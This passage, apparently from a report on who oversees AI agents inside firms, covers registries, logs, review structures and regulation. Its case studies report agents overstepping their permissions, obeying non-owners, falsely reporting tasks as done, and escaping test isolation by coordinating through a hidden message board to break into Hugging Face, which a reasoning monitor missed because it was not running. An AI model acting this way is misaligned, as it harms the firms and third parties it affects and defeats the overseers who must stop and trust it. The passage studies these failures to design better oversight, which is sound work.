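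Switching off every agent whose sponsor has left isn't safe either. *Troubleshooting*, a community guide for administrators, gives two example complaints to diagnose. In one, agents still show a sponsor who left three weeks ago. In the other, agents went off overnight after a sponsor left, which broke production. The examples don't show how often either happens. At the retailer, a shutoff like this could stop every team's payments because one person in finance resigned.

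Inactivity is a safer signal, but it misses orphaned agents that are still active, such as a refund agent that works every day. A preview policy in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

### Five places where one refund can lose its owner

Suppose the retailer has bought systems like these and listed its 120 agents in them before the weekend of the duplicate refunds. On Saturday, a support employee notices two refunds for one coat and tries to find someone who can stop the duplicate payments.

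The employee starts with the catalog, where the ledger agent's entry names an engineer who moved from finance to another department in the spring. The employee messages the engineer, who reads the message on Monday but can't help. Several people still in finance could have helped, but the owner field was out of date. Naming finance's on-call rotation instead would have avoided this, because the entry would stay correct when the rotation's members changed.

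The lookup tool is harder to trace because it changed while others were using it. Microsoft has administrators approve updates to published agents, and the previous version stays in use until they do. That check wouldn't have covered Friday's release, because the data team changed a tool, not an agent. AWS's version field for tools is optional. Even with a new version number, somebody has to tell the tool's callers about the change, and the data team needs a list of callers to do that.

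Microsoft describes a preview feature that maps a single agent with its 50 most active users and 50 most used tools. To find every agent that calls the lookup tool, the data team might have to open this map for each of the 110 agents that other teams own. Google's traffic view could be quicker if the agents and the tool are all in the registry. Microsoft's map also highlights a connection if more than 1% of the calls to a tool cause errors. Calls to the lookup tool caused no errors that weekend, so its connection to the refund agent would have looked healthy.

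The log might not show which agent made the call. In Foundry, all the agents in a project share one identity until someone publishes them, which gives each agent its own. If support had kept its ten agents unpublished in one project, they would have the same problem as agents that share an account. Entra's sponsor rule wouldn't help, because it applies to the identity, so one named sponsor could cover all ten agents.

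Ownership can also get lost when one team builds an agent out of other teams' agents. Suppose the retailer's shops team makes a returns agent that relies on support's refund agent and finance's ledger agent. Administrators can connect up to ten more agents to an existing one, according to Wombatech's copy of the Microsoft page *Understand agent details in Microsoft 365 admin center*. The instructions are to search for an agent, tick it and save, with no step for getting its owner's approval.

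The returns agent has a sponsor in the shops team who can turn it off but can't repair the agents it relies on. If support disables the refund agent on Saturday, returns fail in every shop, and support may not know why the shops are complaining. The entries for all three agents are correct, including the names, but nobody has agreed to answer for how the agents behave together.

Finally, the agent may never have been registered. A finance analyst might run an agent on a laptop, under their own login, to issue goodwill refunds. The agent would have no entry, and the ledger's log would show only the analyst. Automatic registration wouldn't find it, since AWS detects agents that run on its own platform and Google registers those on its managed runtime, as Kortix explains.

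A page in Microsoft's admin center now lists employees' devices that run OpenClaw, the open-source agent that *No One to Blame* examined, and Microsoft plans to cover other agents, including Claude Code. Such a list may be the best clue to who owns an agent, since a laptop usually has one known user. But that user may not know that other people depend on the agent.

A firm can also make registration a condition of access. Google Cloud says other services can use the registry's identifiers to control which agents reach a firm's data. This works well for agents with their own credentials, but the analyst's agent would still get access because the ledger can't distinguish it from the analyst.

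Changes to a registry can abruptly expose orphaned agents. Microsoft warned in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) that agents would stop working unless administrators re-registered them by June 15. An orphaned agent may have nobody to re-register it, so the firm might not learn that it exists until it fails and disrupts a process that depends on it, such as payroll.

### What a log needs to hold

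An investigator who can't find the right person in the catalog can try to work backward from the payments. This is possible only if the log connects each call to the one that caused it. A usable record of the coat refund might look like this:

| Entry | Agent or tool | Started by | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund agent | A customer's return | March | Began the refund case |
| 2 | Lookup tool | Entry 1 | Friday's release | Returned customers W-204 and L-871 |
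| 3 | Ledger agent | Entry 1 | May | Paid $90 for W-204 |
| 4 | Ledger agent | Entry 1 | May | Paid $90 for L-871 |

Without the "started by" column, the payments look like refunds to two different customers. The investigator also needs the versions to connect the payments to Friday's change. If the results are missing, the investigator can see that the refund agent called the lookup tool but not that the tool returned two records.

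Filling in the "started by" column requires the refund agent to attach an identifier to its request and the ledger agent to store it and pass it on. If finance's software drops the identifier, the record of who started the action ends there, even if both teams keep detailed logs. A firm therefore needs one rule for all its agents, and somebody has to check that each new agent follows it.

Without identifiers, an investigator can try to match calls by time, but this is unreliable when calls are frequent. Suppose the support team's agents make 300 lookups an hour through one account, and a payment can follow its lookup by up to ten seconds. If the other lookups arrive at random, there is about a 57% chance that at least one of them also falls in the ten seconds before a given payment, leaving the investigator with more than one candidate.

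According to Microsoft, the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach the company's services, don't distinguish agents from other callers. Requests from an agent's identity appear as requests from an application, and requests from an agent's user account appear as requests from a user. An investigator has to combine these logs with sign-in records to find out which callers were agents. The combined records show who made a call, but not which earlier call led to it.

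Summaries can't replace the individual entries either. Microsoft's map of a single agent combines activity over the last 7 or 30 days. It could show that the refund agent had called the lookup tool 5,000 times, but not which call preceded the second payment for the coat.

A good log should also record who owned the agent at the time of each call. If the refund agent's sponsor left on Thursday and the catalog now shows the manager, an investigator on Monday might assume the manager had been in charge for months. The log could store the sponsor's name with each call, or the registry could keep dated copies of its entries. This matters for fairness as well as for repairs, since Thompson wouldn't blame a manager who had no way of knowing about the agent.

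Still, a complete chain would mainly help the retailer establish what caused the duplicate refunds. The log would show that the data team's release preceded the first double payment, but not whether that team had a duty to warn support, which depends on what the two teams had agreed.

### How many firms could do this?

Product documents describe what a firm can record but give little evidence of what firms actually do. A firm may buy a registry and never set up its notifications, or name sponsors who ignore the notifications. The products also change quickly. In May 2026, a Microsoft employee wrote that periodic ownership reviews were "handled manually" and that the company planned more automation. By the autumn, Microsoft's documentation described a preview feature that prompts people to reconfirm that an agent is still needed.

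The Bank of England's survey of UK financial firms found that nearly all had AI policies and about half had ongoing monitoring. These figures do not fill the gap, because a firm could have both and still be unable to list its agents, name an owner for each or stop any particular one.

Security and governance companies also run surveys, and they profit if the answers are alarming. Interpreting their results requires knowing who answered and what they were asked. A firm can truthfully answer yes to "Do you have an inventory of your AI agents?" when the inventory is a spreadsheet that lists half of them. A technology chief also can't count agents that nobody has reported. The surveys could therefore understate the problem as well as overstate it.

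A firm can get a better estimate of how many agents it has by comparing two lists, as biologists do when they count fish by marking and releasing some and then catching more. Suppose the retailer's registry contains 96 agents, and a separate scan of its network finds 60, of which 48 are in the registry. The scan found half of the registered agents. If it also found half of the unregistered ones, which would be the other 12, then the retailer has 24 unregistered agents and 120 in total.

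| | In the registry | Not in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the scan | 48 | 12 |
| Missed by the scan | 48 | About 12 |

The last 12 are agents that neither list contains, so no one would report them in a survey. The estimate is probably too low, because an agent on a private laptop is likely to be missing from both the registry and the scan. It is still more informative than Microsoft's count of "unmanaged agents", which can include only agents its software has found.

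The retailer could test its ownership records in a similar way. It could choose 20 of its 120 agents at random and ask the person named as each one's owner to explain what the agent does and turn it off briefly at a safe time. If 15 of the 120 agents had owners who couldn't do this, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The test would take a few days and would check whether the named person knows about the job and whether the off switch works, neither of which a catalog entry can establish.

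## Incidents in which no team held the whole picture

Testing an off switch in advance costs much less than looking for one in an emergency. On August 1, 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, spent about 45 minutes trying to work out why their own software was flooding the market with orders. They left the software connected while they looked for the cause, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software contained no AI, but the case resembles the retailer's duplicate refunds in several ways, and a regulator investigated it in unusual detail.

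### Knight Capital

The fullest account of the Knight Capital incident is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but never deleted it. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

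In July 2012 Knight updated its router for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace the old Power Peg code, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the release, and Knight had no written release procedure for the router, although other groups at the firm had them for their systems. When the new orders arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

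Moving the counter did no harm while nobody ran Power Peg, and reusing the setting would have done none if Power Peg had been gone from every server. Several groups then had part of the information they needed to stop the trading:

| Group at Knight | What it had that morning | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients of automated emails | 97 messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody had designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them |
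| Senior staff watching the risk monitor | A fast-growing position in one account | The monitor didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and going over it stopped nothing |
| Technology staff | The code and the servers | They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Compliance staff | An incomplete description of the firm's controls | Their reviews hadn't considered that the router might malfunction |

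The technology staff, who had the most power to help, made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The emails began at about 8:01 and came roughly once a minute until the market opened at 9:30. They resemble the hypothetical Saturday alert that three of the retailer's teams received and ignored, except that Knight's staff mostly weren't reading them, so responsibility had little chance to diffuse. If all 97 had gone to one person who had no instruction to read them, the result would probably have been the same. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the release could have averted the loss, as could a procedure for monitoring the emails. An error and an oversight gap therefore explain the case without diffusion.

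Diffusion is more plausible in Knight's paperwork. In March 2012 the chief executive signed an annual certification about the firm's trading controls, after eight senior employees had signed their own. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, instead of certifying that the controls did comply, and didn't notice the difference. Perhaps each signer read less carefully because eight others were signing, but the SEC found that the employees sincerely believed Knight was complying, and a sole signer with that belief would have signed too.

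Knight also had a warning in October 2011, ten months before the disaster, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The retailer would make the same mistake if it repaired the lookup tool and never examined the other paths between its teams.

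Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC charged only the firm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. Thompson would probably hold others responsible besides the technician who missed a server. Whoever left unused code on live servers, and whoever let the router's team release software without a second check, should have expected a mistake like this sooner or later.

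### Two disputed incidents at Amazon

Reports about AI agents inside firms are usually much less detailed. In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to an AWS service that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't required the second approval that changes normally need.

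Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts disagree about whether to call this an AI error, but they are compatible on the main facts. An agent had more power than anyone had intended, and no second person checked what it was about to do. Neither account describes anyone seeing a warning and leaving it to a colleague. Excessive permissions caused the incident, which could also have happened at a company with one employee.

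Amazon may have made the engineer a moral crumple zone by calling the event "user error", especially if someone else had configured the role. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer that description. But its remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, didn't single out the engineer.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have.

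This is closer to the retailer's problem because the error passed through several parts. The wiki was out of date, the AI tool turned it into advice, the engineer trusted the advice, and other systems spread the damage. Responsibility for a wiki can easily diffuse, because every reader who notices an outdated page can leave it for the next reader to fix. But Amazon didn't say who was supposed to maintain the page or whether anyone had noticed the problem, so it is only a guess that this happened here.

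Basic facts about the March incident are unsettled. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted Amazon's post as blaming advice from "an agent", but the post on Amazon's site now reads "an AI tool". Roytburg also relayed the Financial Times' finding that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for such changes, but Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirements. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the remedy was or whether it worked.

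### An unapproved answer at Meta

In March 2026 The Information, citing internal messages and an incident report, reported an incident at Meta. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. This led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

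The missing approval was clearly one cause, but somebody presumably also followed the agent's advice, and Meta's systems presumably let that person open up the data. Whoever followed the advice may have assumed that the engineer had checked it. If so, that person relied on a check that never happened, much as the second inspectors in some of the laboratory studies relied on a colleague's. The engineer had no chance to check the advice before the agent posted it, and so wasn't leaving the check to anyone else. Excessive permissions and misplaced trust seem enough to explain what happened.

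### When an agent obeys someone else

Meta's tool was similar to OpenClaw, the software on which Shapira and colleagues ran the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make these agents fail. The resulting case studies are better documented than press reports and involve agents with different owners.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish three parties who might share responsibility for what an agent does: its owner, the provider of the underlying model, and non-owners, who deal with the agent but have no authority over it. The agents sometimes obeyed non-owners anyway. They also disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another.

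In one case, a conflict arose over keeping some information confidential. An agent with no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email client instead, and never properly verified that the information was gone. It wouldn't have done this without the conflict, the missing tool and the model's poor judgment, so the people involved, the owner and the provider all contributed. Only the owner could have limited the agent's control over its email beforehand. Shapira and colleagues don't settle how to divide responsibility in such cases and call on legal scholars and policymakers to address it.

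Several agents also reported tasks as complete when they weren't. This would make it harder for a firm to hold anyone responsible. If the retailer's refund agent falsely reported that it had cancelled a duplicate payment, support and finance would both think the matter was closed, rather than each expecting the other to handle it.

Excessive permissions explain much of what went wrong. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Diffusion of responsibility among the owners probably played little part, since each agent had an owner and people often stepped in to restart failed jobs. A firm with hundreds of agents couldn't give them that much attention. The study can't show how common the failures are, because the researchers were looking for them and one example was enough to demonstrate each. The agents resisted some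 other attempts to make them fail.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

A later case is much better documented and comes closer to diffusion of responsibility. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

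The agents came from separate training runs and tests, and OpenAI intended most of them to be isolated from one another. But many used the same server to install software, with the same credential, and they began leaving messages for one another on it. Since the agents weren't meant to interact, there was little reason for any team to have the job of watching their interactions. The technical report by OpenAI shows how much different staff knew:

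| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the board | They advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on July 7 |
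| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI had seen the message board twice before July 5, but those leading the response that day didn't know it existed. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board. By July 8 the agents had made a new one, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

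Only the first of these failures, in late May, looks much like diffusion. A team saw something that was clearly not allowed, and the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Team members may have assumed that security already knew. They may also have thought the behavior was harmless, or told someone who did nothing. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices involved. On June 27 the on-call staff didn't leave the problem to others; they investigated and made a decision, which turned out to be wrong. On July 5 the leaders acted on what they knew, and the division of labor had kept the rest from them, as in Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch.

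The technical safeguards were also weak. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The page would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, but the people who responded to the June alert had let it continue.

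OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an engineer who is unsure no longer has to justify stopping.

It is less clear who will answer for the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI's explanation is rather impersonal. It wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the response, the kind of phrase Thompson criticized in the September 11 report. In its blog post, OpenAI wrote that early signals "should have triggered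 an earlier response", but in its technical report it wrote only that some "could have". The blog post comes closer to admitting that someone neglected a duty.

Outside investigators couldn't settle what OpenAI's staff knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the agents. The evidence about what staff knew therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

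Some agents also let others decide for them. One recognized that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. When another agent posted "GO", it treated the message as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no authority to approve this. This is closer to obedience than to diffusion of responsibility. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

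The retailer's agents would be much less likely to attack anyone than the models in OpenAI's tests, which ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But teams can fail to share information even when no agent hacks anything. One team at the retailer could just as easily notice a strange refund while another restarts the refund agent without hearing about it.

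### Which incidents become public

A regulator investigated Knight, leaks exposed the incidents at Amazon and Meta, and Hugging Face announced its intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The retailer's duplicate refunds would probably have stayed private, since no outsider lost money. The same is probably true of most cases in which three teams wait for one another and the firm slowly loses a modest sum. Public reports may therefore underrepresent diffusion of responsibility. They also leave out the cases that ended well, as the sociologists' studies of disasters do.

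Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The SEC didn't report how many such messages Knight's staff received on a normal morning, so it's unclear how much the 97 emails should have stood out. OpenAI's on-call staff were dealing with a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, and stopping every test that set off a security alert might have meant stopping most tests.

Employees and regulators, like firms, have an interest in how these incidents are described. Some of the AWS employees who spoke to the Financial Times were skeptical of AI tools, and Amazon was tracking whether 80% of its developers used them every week. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it looked for missing controls and had little reason to ask what each recipient of the emails assumed the others were doing.

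An investigator who wants to identify diffusion has to ask people, preferably within days, whether they thought anyone else had reported the problem, and who. It would be better to ask this of each member of the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May than to ask whether their colleagues' presence affected them, because the seizure experiment suggests that people's own view of that is unreliable.

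## Structures for assigning oversight as agent numbers grow

A firm that wants to avoid an incident like OpenAI's would probably start by giving every agent an owner. The retailer would need 120 names, which one person could collect in a week or two. But most of the possible interactions between agents would still have no owner, because their number grows much faster than the number of agents.

If 12 teams each run ten agents, the firm has 120 agents and, by the formula n(n − 1)/2, 7,140 possible pairs. Each team has 45 pairs among its own agents, which makes 540 across the 12 teams. The other 6,600 pairs, about 92%, join agents from different teams. If every team doubles its agents, the number of cross-team pairs quadruples.

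| Agents in 12 equal teams | Possible pairs | Cross-team pairs | Live cross-team links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,770 | 1,650 | 90 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 6,600 | 180 |
| 240 | 28,680 | 26,400 | 360 |
| 480 | 114,960 | 105,600 | 720 |

A live link is a logged connection in which one team's agent actually calls another team's agent or tool. The last column assumes an average of 1.5 live links per agent.

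### Why logs should set the workload

Checking the retailer's 6,600 cross-team pairs at half an hour each would take 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. Most of that time would go on pairs that never exchange a message, such as a payroll agent and an agent that plans store layouts. Checking only the 180 pairs that do exchange messages would take 90 hours. Those pairs probably belong to a couple of dozen business processes, such as refunds and restocking, so the retailer might need about 25 people to look after them.

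The pair count also misses some dangers. The duplicate refunds passed through the lookup tool, which appears in no pair because it isn't an agent. Longer chains are even harder to list in advance, since 120 agents could form nearly 1.7 million chains of three. The logs show which of these chains occur.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends logging the full chain of actions and giving overseers a graph of how information flows between agents. It sorts deployments by who can impose controls. An organization that governs every agent can impose any control, while organizations that share an environment need an agreement. The framework allows a single team to count as an "organization", which suits the retailer. Its chief executive could order any control, but in daily work the support and finance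 teams have to negotiate as two separate companies would.

Logs also can't show a call before it happens, so the first call between two teams' agents should trigger a review. Agents can affect each other without any call, as when OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a software server. A log of direct calls would not have shown those messages. The retailer's graph therefore has to include shared files and memory, with a link wherever one team's agent reads what another team's agent has written.

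### Owners of agents and owners of processes

Naming an owner for each agent is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and lets people know whom to call. The Australian framework would tie each agent's identity to a named person who oversees its settings and behavior, and would give copies of the same agent separate identities. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) adds that firms should assign responsibility only where control exists. An owner who can't change or stop an agent can serve only as a contact for it.

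One agent may need two kinds of owner. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates the people who use an agent's output from those who build and tune the agent. In customer support, a manager might answer for how staff use the refund agent, and an engineer for how it works. This proposal comes from a consultancy and is untested, and the two owners could disagree about where their responsibilities divide. If the agent pays a refund twice because nobody wrote a rule for loyalty cards, either person could plausibly blame the other.

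Neither kind of owner covers the handoffs. All 120 of the retailer's agents had an owner on the weekend of the duplicate refunds.

An owner for each end-to-end process could close that gap. The refund owner would answer for everything from the customer's return to the payment, and could see the whole call chain and stop refunds without stopping other payments. This person would also test the chain as a whole, as the framework recommends.

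The process owner could also define shared terms. The framework warns that agents from different organizations can use the same word with different meanings. At the retailer, support used "customer" to mean a person, while finance used it to mean a customer number. For vague handoffs, the framework recommends replacing free text with fixed fields. If every refund request had to include the return number, the ledger agent could have detected that both requests were for the same coat.

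Process ownership is burdensome, mainly because it cuts across the teams' own authority. Suppose 15 processes use the lookup tool and each process owner can veto changes to it. If each owner independently holds up 10% of the changes, about 79% of changes will be held up by at least one owner. It would be better for each owner to supply a few test cases that run automatically whenever the tool changes. A test case in which a customer with two records makes a return would have stopped Friday's release.

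This structure fails where processes overlap. For example, a refund may also cancel loyalty points, and the owners of the refund and loyalty processes could each assume the other checks the result. An owner may also check for the wrong thing, which may explain why a safety lead helped teams of AI agents a lot on one software task but little on another.

### Who can stop an agent

The process owner won't always be at work, so somebody else needs the power to intervene. The obvious choice at the retailer is the platform team, which can already revoke credentials. The framework lists powers that reviewers need, including pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to a tool, rolling back actions that haven't taken full effect, and returning the work to people. Stopping an agent should also stop any agents it has started, or they may keep running unsupervised.

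People who can advise an agent don't necessarily have any power over it. The framework retells an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file named after the list, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The search ended only when a person intervened.

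The platform team doesn't know the business well enough to tell whether a high refund total comes from a sale or a fault, so it may wait too long or suspend something that is working. Support and finance could help by agreeing in advance on when to suspend, such as when two refunds for one return reach the same bank card. The suspension should also be as narrow as possible. Cutting off the refund agent's access to the ledger for an hour delays some refunds, while suspending the ledger agent stops every team's payments.

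A stop button may also have no effect. Jarmak notes that a review can record a rejection while the software goes ahead, and recommends proving that a review gate can change what the system does. The platform team could submit a harmless request that it has already rejected and check whether it still goes through.

In an emergency that involves several teams, the firm also needs someone to coordinate them. Fire services in California developed a system for this after the wildfires of 1970, and software companies later copied it. One person from any team, the incident commander, takes charge of the response and keeps every job they haven't explicitly given to someone else. In the version described in Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, only the operations group changes the system during an incident. That rule prevents two teams from undoing each other's repairs, but it wouldn't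 have helped Knight Capital, where a single group misdiagnosed the problem.

An incident commander can't help until someone declares an incident. If only managers can declare one, an engineer who sees something odd on Saturday has to find a manager first. Letting anyone declare one leads to false alarms, but these seem acceptable when each takes an hour of a few people's time.

Some developers already give part of this job to an agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a game developer whose alerts start or wake an agent that "owns the incident". The developer can roll back a broken change in 30 seconds and breaks things on purpose to test the recovery. Willison had trouble imagining this with higher stakes but thought it was working surprisingly well for a game. At the retailer, such an agent could probably stop the refunds sooner than a person. A named person would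 still have to answer for the agent's decisions, including any decision to do nothing.

### Keeping the work within reach

Most owners and reviewers have other work to do, so several structures aim to reduce what they have to check.

**Tiers by risk.** The framework would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would review actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact, or in which the agent has little confidence. The retailer's 120 agents submit 600 changes and payments a day, and its four reviewers can check 96 properly. If 15% of the submissions need human review, the reviewers have 90 to check and can just keep up.

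Choosing the tier is hard. A lookup tool that only reads data looks harmless, so Friday's change would probably have passed with only automated checks. The tool should take the tier of the riskiest process that relies on it, but that would send more changes to the reviewers, and even 30 more a day would be too many. Similarly, a rule that people must approve refunds over $500 would let through 200 duplicate refunds of $90 each, or $18,000 in total, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total.

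The framework would also cap each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the cap, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To test whether the cap is low enough, the firm would plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

Under **expiring ownership**, an agent loses its credentials unless its owner renews them, say every 90 days. If an owner leaves on a random day, the agent runs for an average of 45 days before someone has to take it over. At 15 minutes per renewal, the retailer's 120 agents would take 120 hours a year to renew.

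Owners may renew agents without thinking, as people do with software licenses, so the retailer could require a test of the off switch at each renewal. An agent's expiry can also disrupt other teams' work, so it should happen in stages. The firm could first warn the owner and the teams that depend on the agent, then block new callers, and suspend the agent only if nobody takes it over.

**Limits on creating agents.** The firm could limit each owner to ten agents, or require a team to retire one agent before adding another. The framework proposes capping how many sub-agents run at once and the resources they use, and setting time limits after which agents shut down automatically. These caps limit the damage when an agent keeps creating others.

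Limits on how many agents a team may run delay useful work, and teams can get around them. A team at its limit might leave new agents unregistered, or combine five jobs in one large agent, which is harder to oversee than five small ones but counts as one. A cap on what agents may do, such as total payments per day, is harder to avoid.

### Separate checkers

Separation of duties means nobody can both make a decision and approve it. Accountants use it to prevent fraud, and it can also catch honest mistakes. The retailer could apply it to agents by requiring a second team to approve each change to a shared tool, or by requiring one agent to request a payment and another to release it.

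The retailer already had the second arrangement, but the ledger agent received all its information from the refund agent. A second checker needs its own source of information, such as the warehouse's record of how many coats came back.

According to the framework, agents that receive a request tend to assume that somebody has authorized it. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments can then get one made by asking an agent that is. The framework recommends checking authority again at every important step and giving each agent in the chain less power than the one before.

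Using a different AI model as the checker helps less than one might hope. In a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited in the framework, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Human second checkers often relax when they know that someone else is checking.

Researchers have tested only some of these structures, and seldom in the setting where firms would use them.

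| Structure | Closest test | Position for firms with many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner per agent | Meta's trial of naming a code reviewer | In use, effect untested |
| Owner per process | Safety leads in teams of AI agents, with mixed results | Proposed, untested with human owners |
| Platform team that can suspend agents | Practice only | In use, effect untested |
| Tiers by risk | Practice only | In official guidance, effect untested |
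| Expiring ownership | Practice only | Available in products, effect untested |
| Limits on creating agents | Practice only | Proposed |
| Separation of duties | Laboratory experiments on second checkers, with mixed results | In use, effect untested |
| Incident commander | Long use in emergencies and conventional software | Untested for agents |

### What regulators require

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, comes closest to what the retailer lacks. A bank has to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and draw up a map of how those responsibilities fit together. Every business activity needs a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, so a payment process that spans departments can't be left with nobody responsible. If something goes wrong there, the regulator can penalize the manager only if it shows that they didn't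 take the steps someone in that job could reasonably have taken.

The TSB case shows how this works for technology. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many then couldn't use their accounts. SABIS, a company in the same group, ran the new system with the help of many subcontractors. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. He had accepted SABIS's assurance that it was ready without enough evidence. Regulators had separately fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022.

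Abarca's position resembles that of a process owner at the retailer who accepts the data team's word that the lookup tool has passed its tests. The regulator didn't need to show that Abarca had built anything badly. But the fine came five years after the failure, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the regime makes banks more careful. The rules are also under review. The Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime in July 2025, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what it expects of senior managers when AI harms consumers.

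US banking regulators have taken a different approach. On April 17, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the regulators' main guidance since 2011 on the mathematical models that banks use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) issued the same guidance to national banks. The new guidance recommends naming the individuals responsible for each key activity, keeping an inventory of models, and assessing their risk in aggregate, including the risk from "interactions and dependencies among models". It also calls for challenge by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed.

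That would be good advice for the retailer, but a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to work out their own controls for agents. The guidance isn't enforceable even for other models. Examiners won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

Other US authorities are trying to fill the gap. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies. The OCC (2026) has also written a framework for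 examiners that does cover agents, under the heading "Super Intelligence". It has sections on accountability, human control and risk tiers, though the OCC describes the tiers and controls as illustrative.

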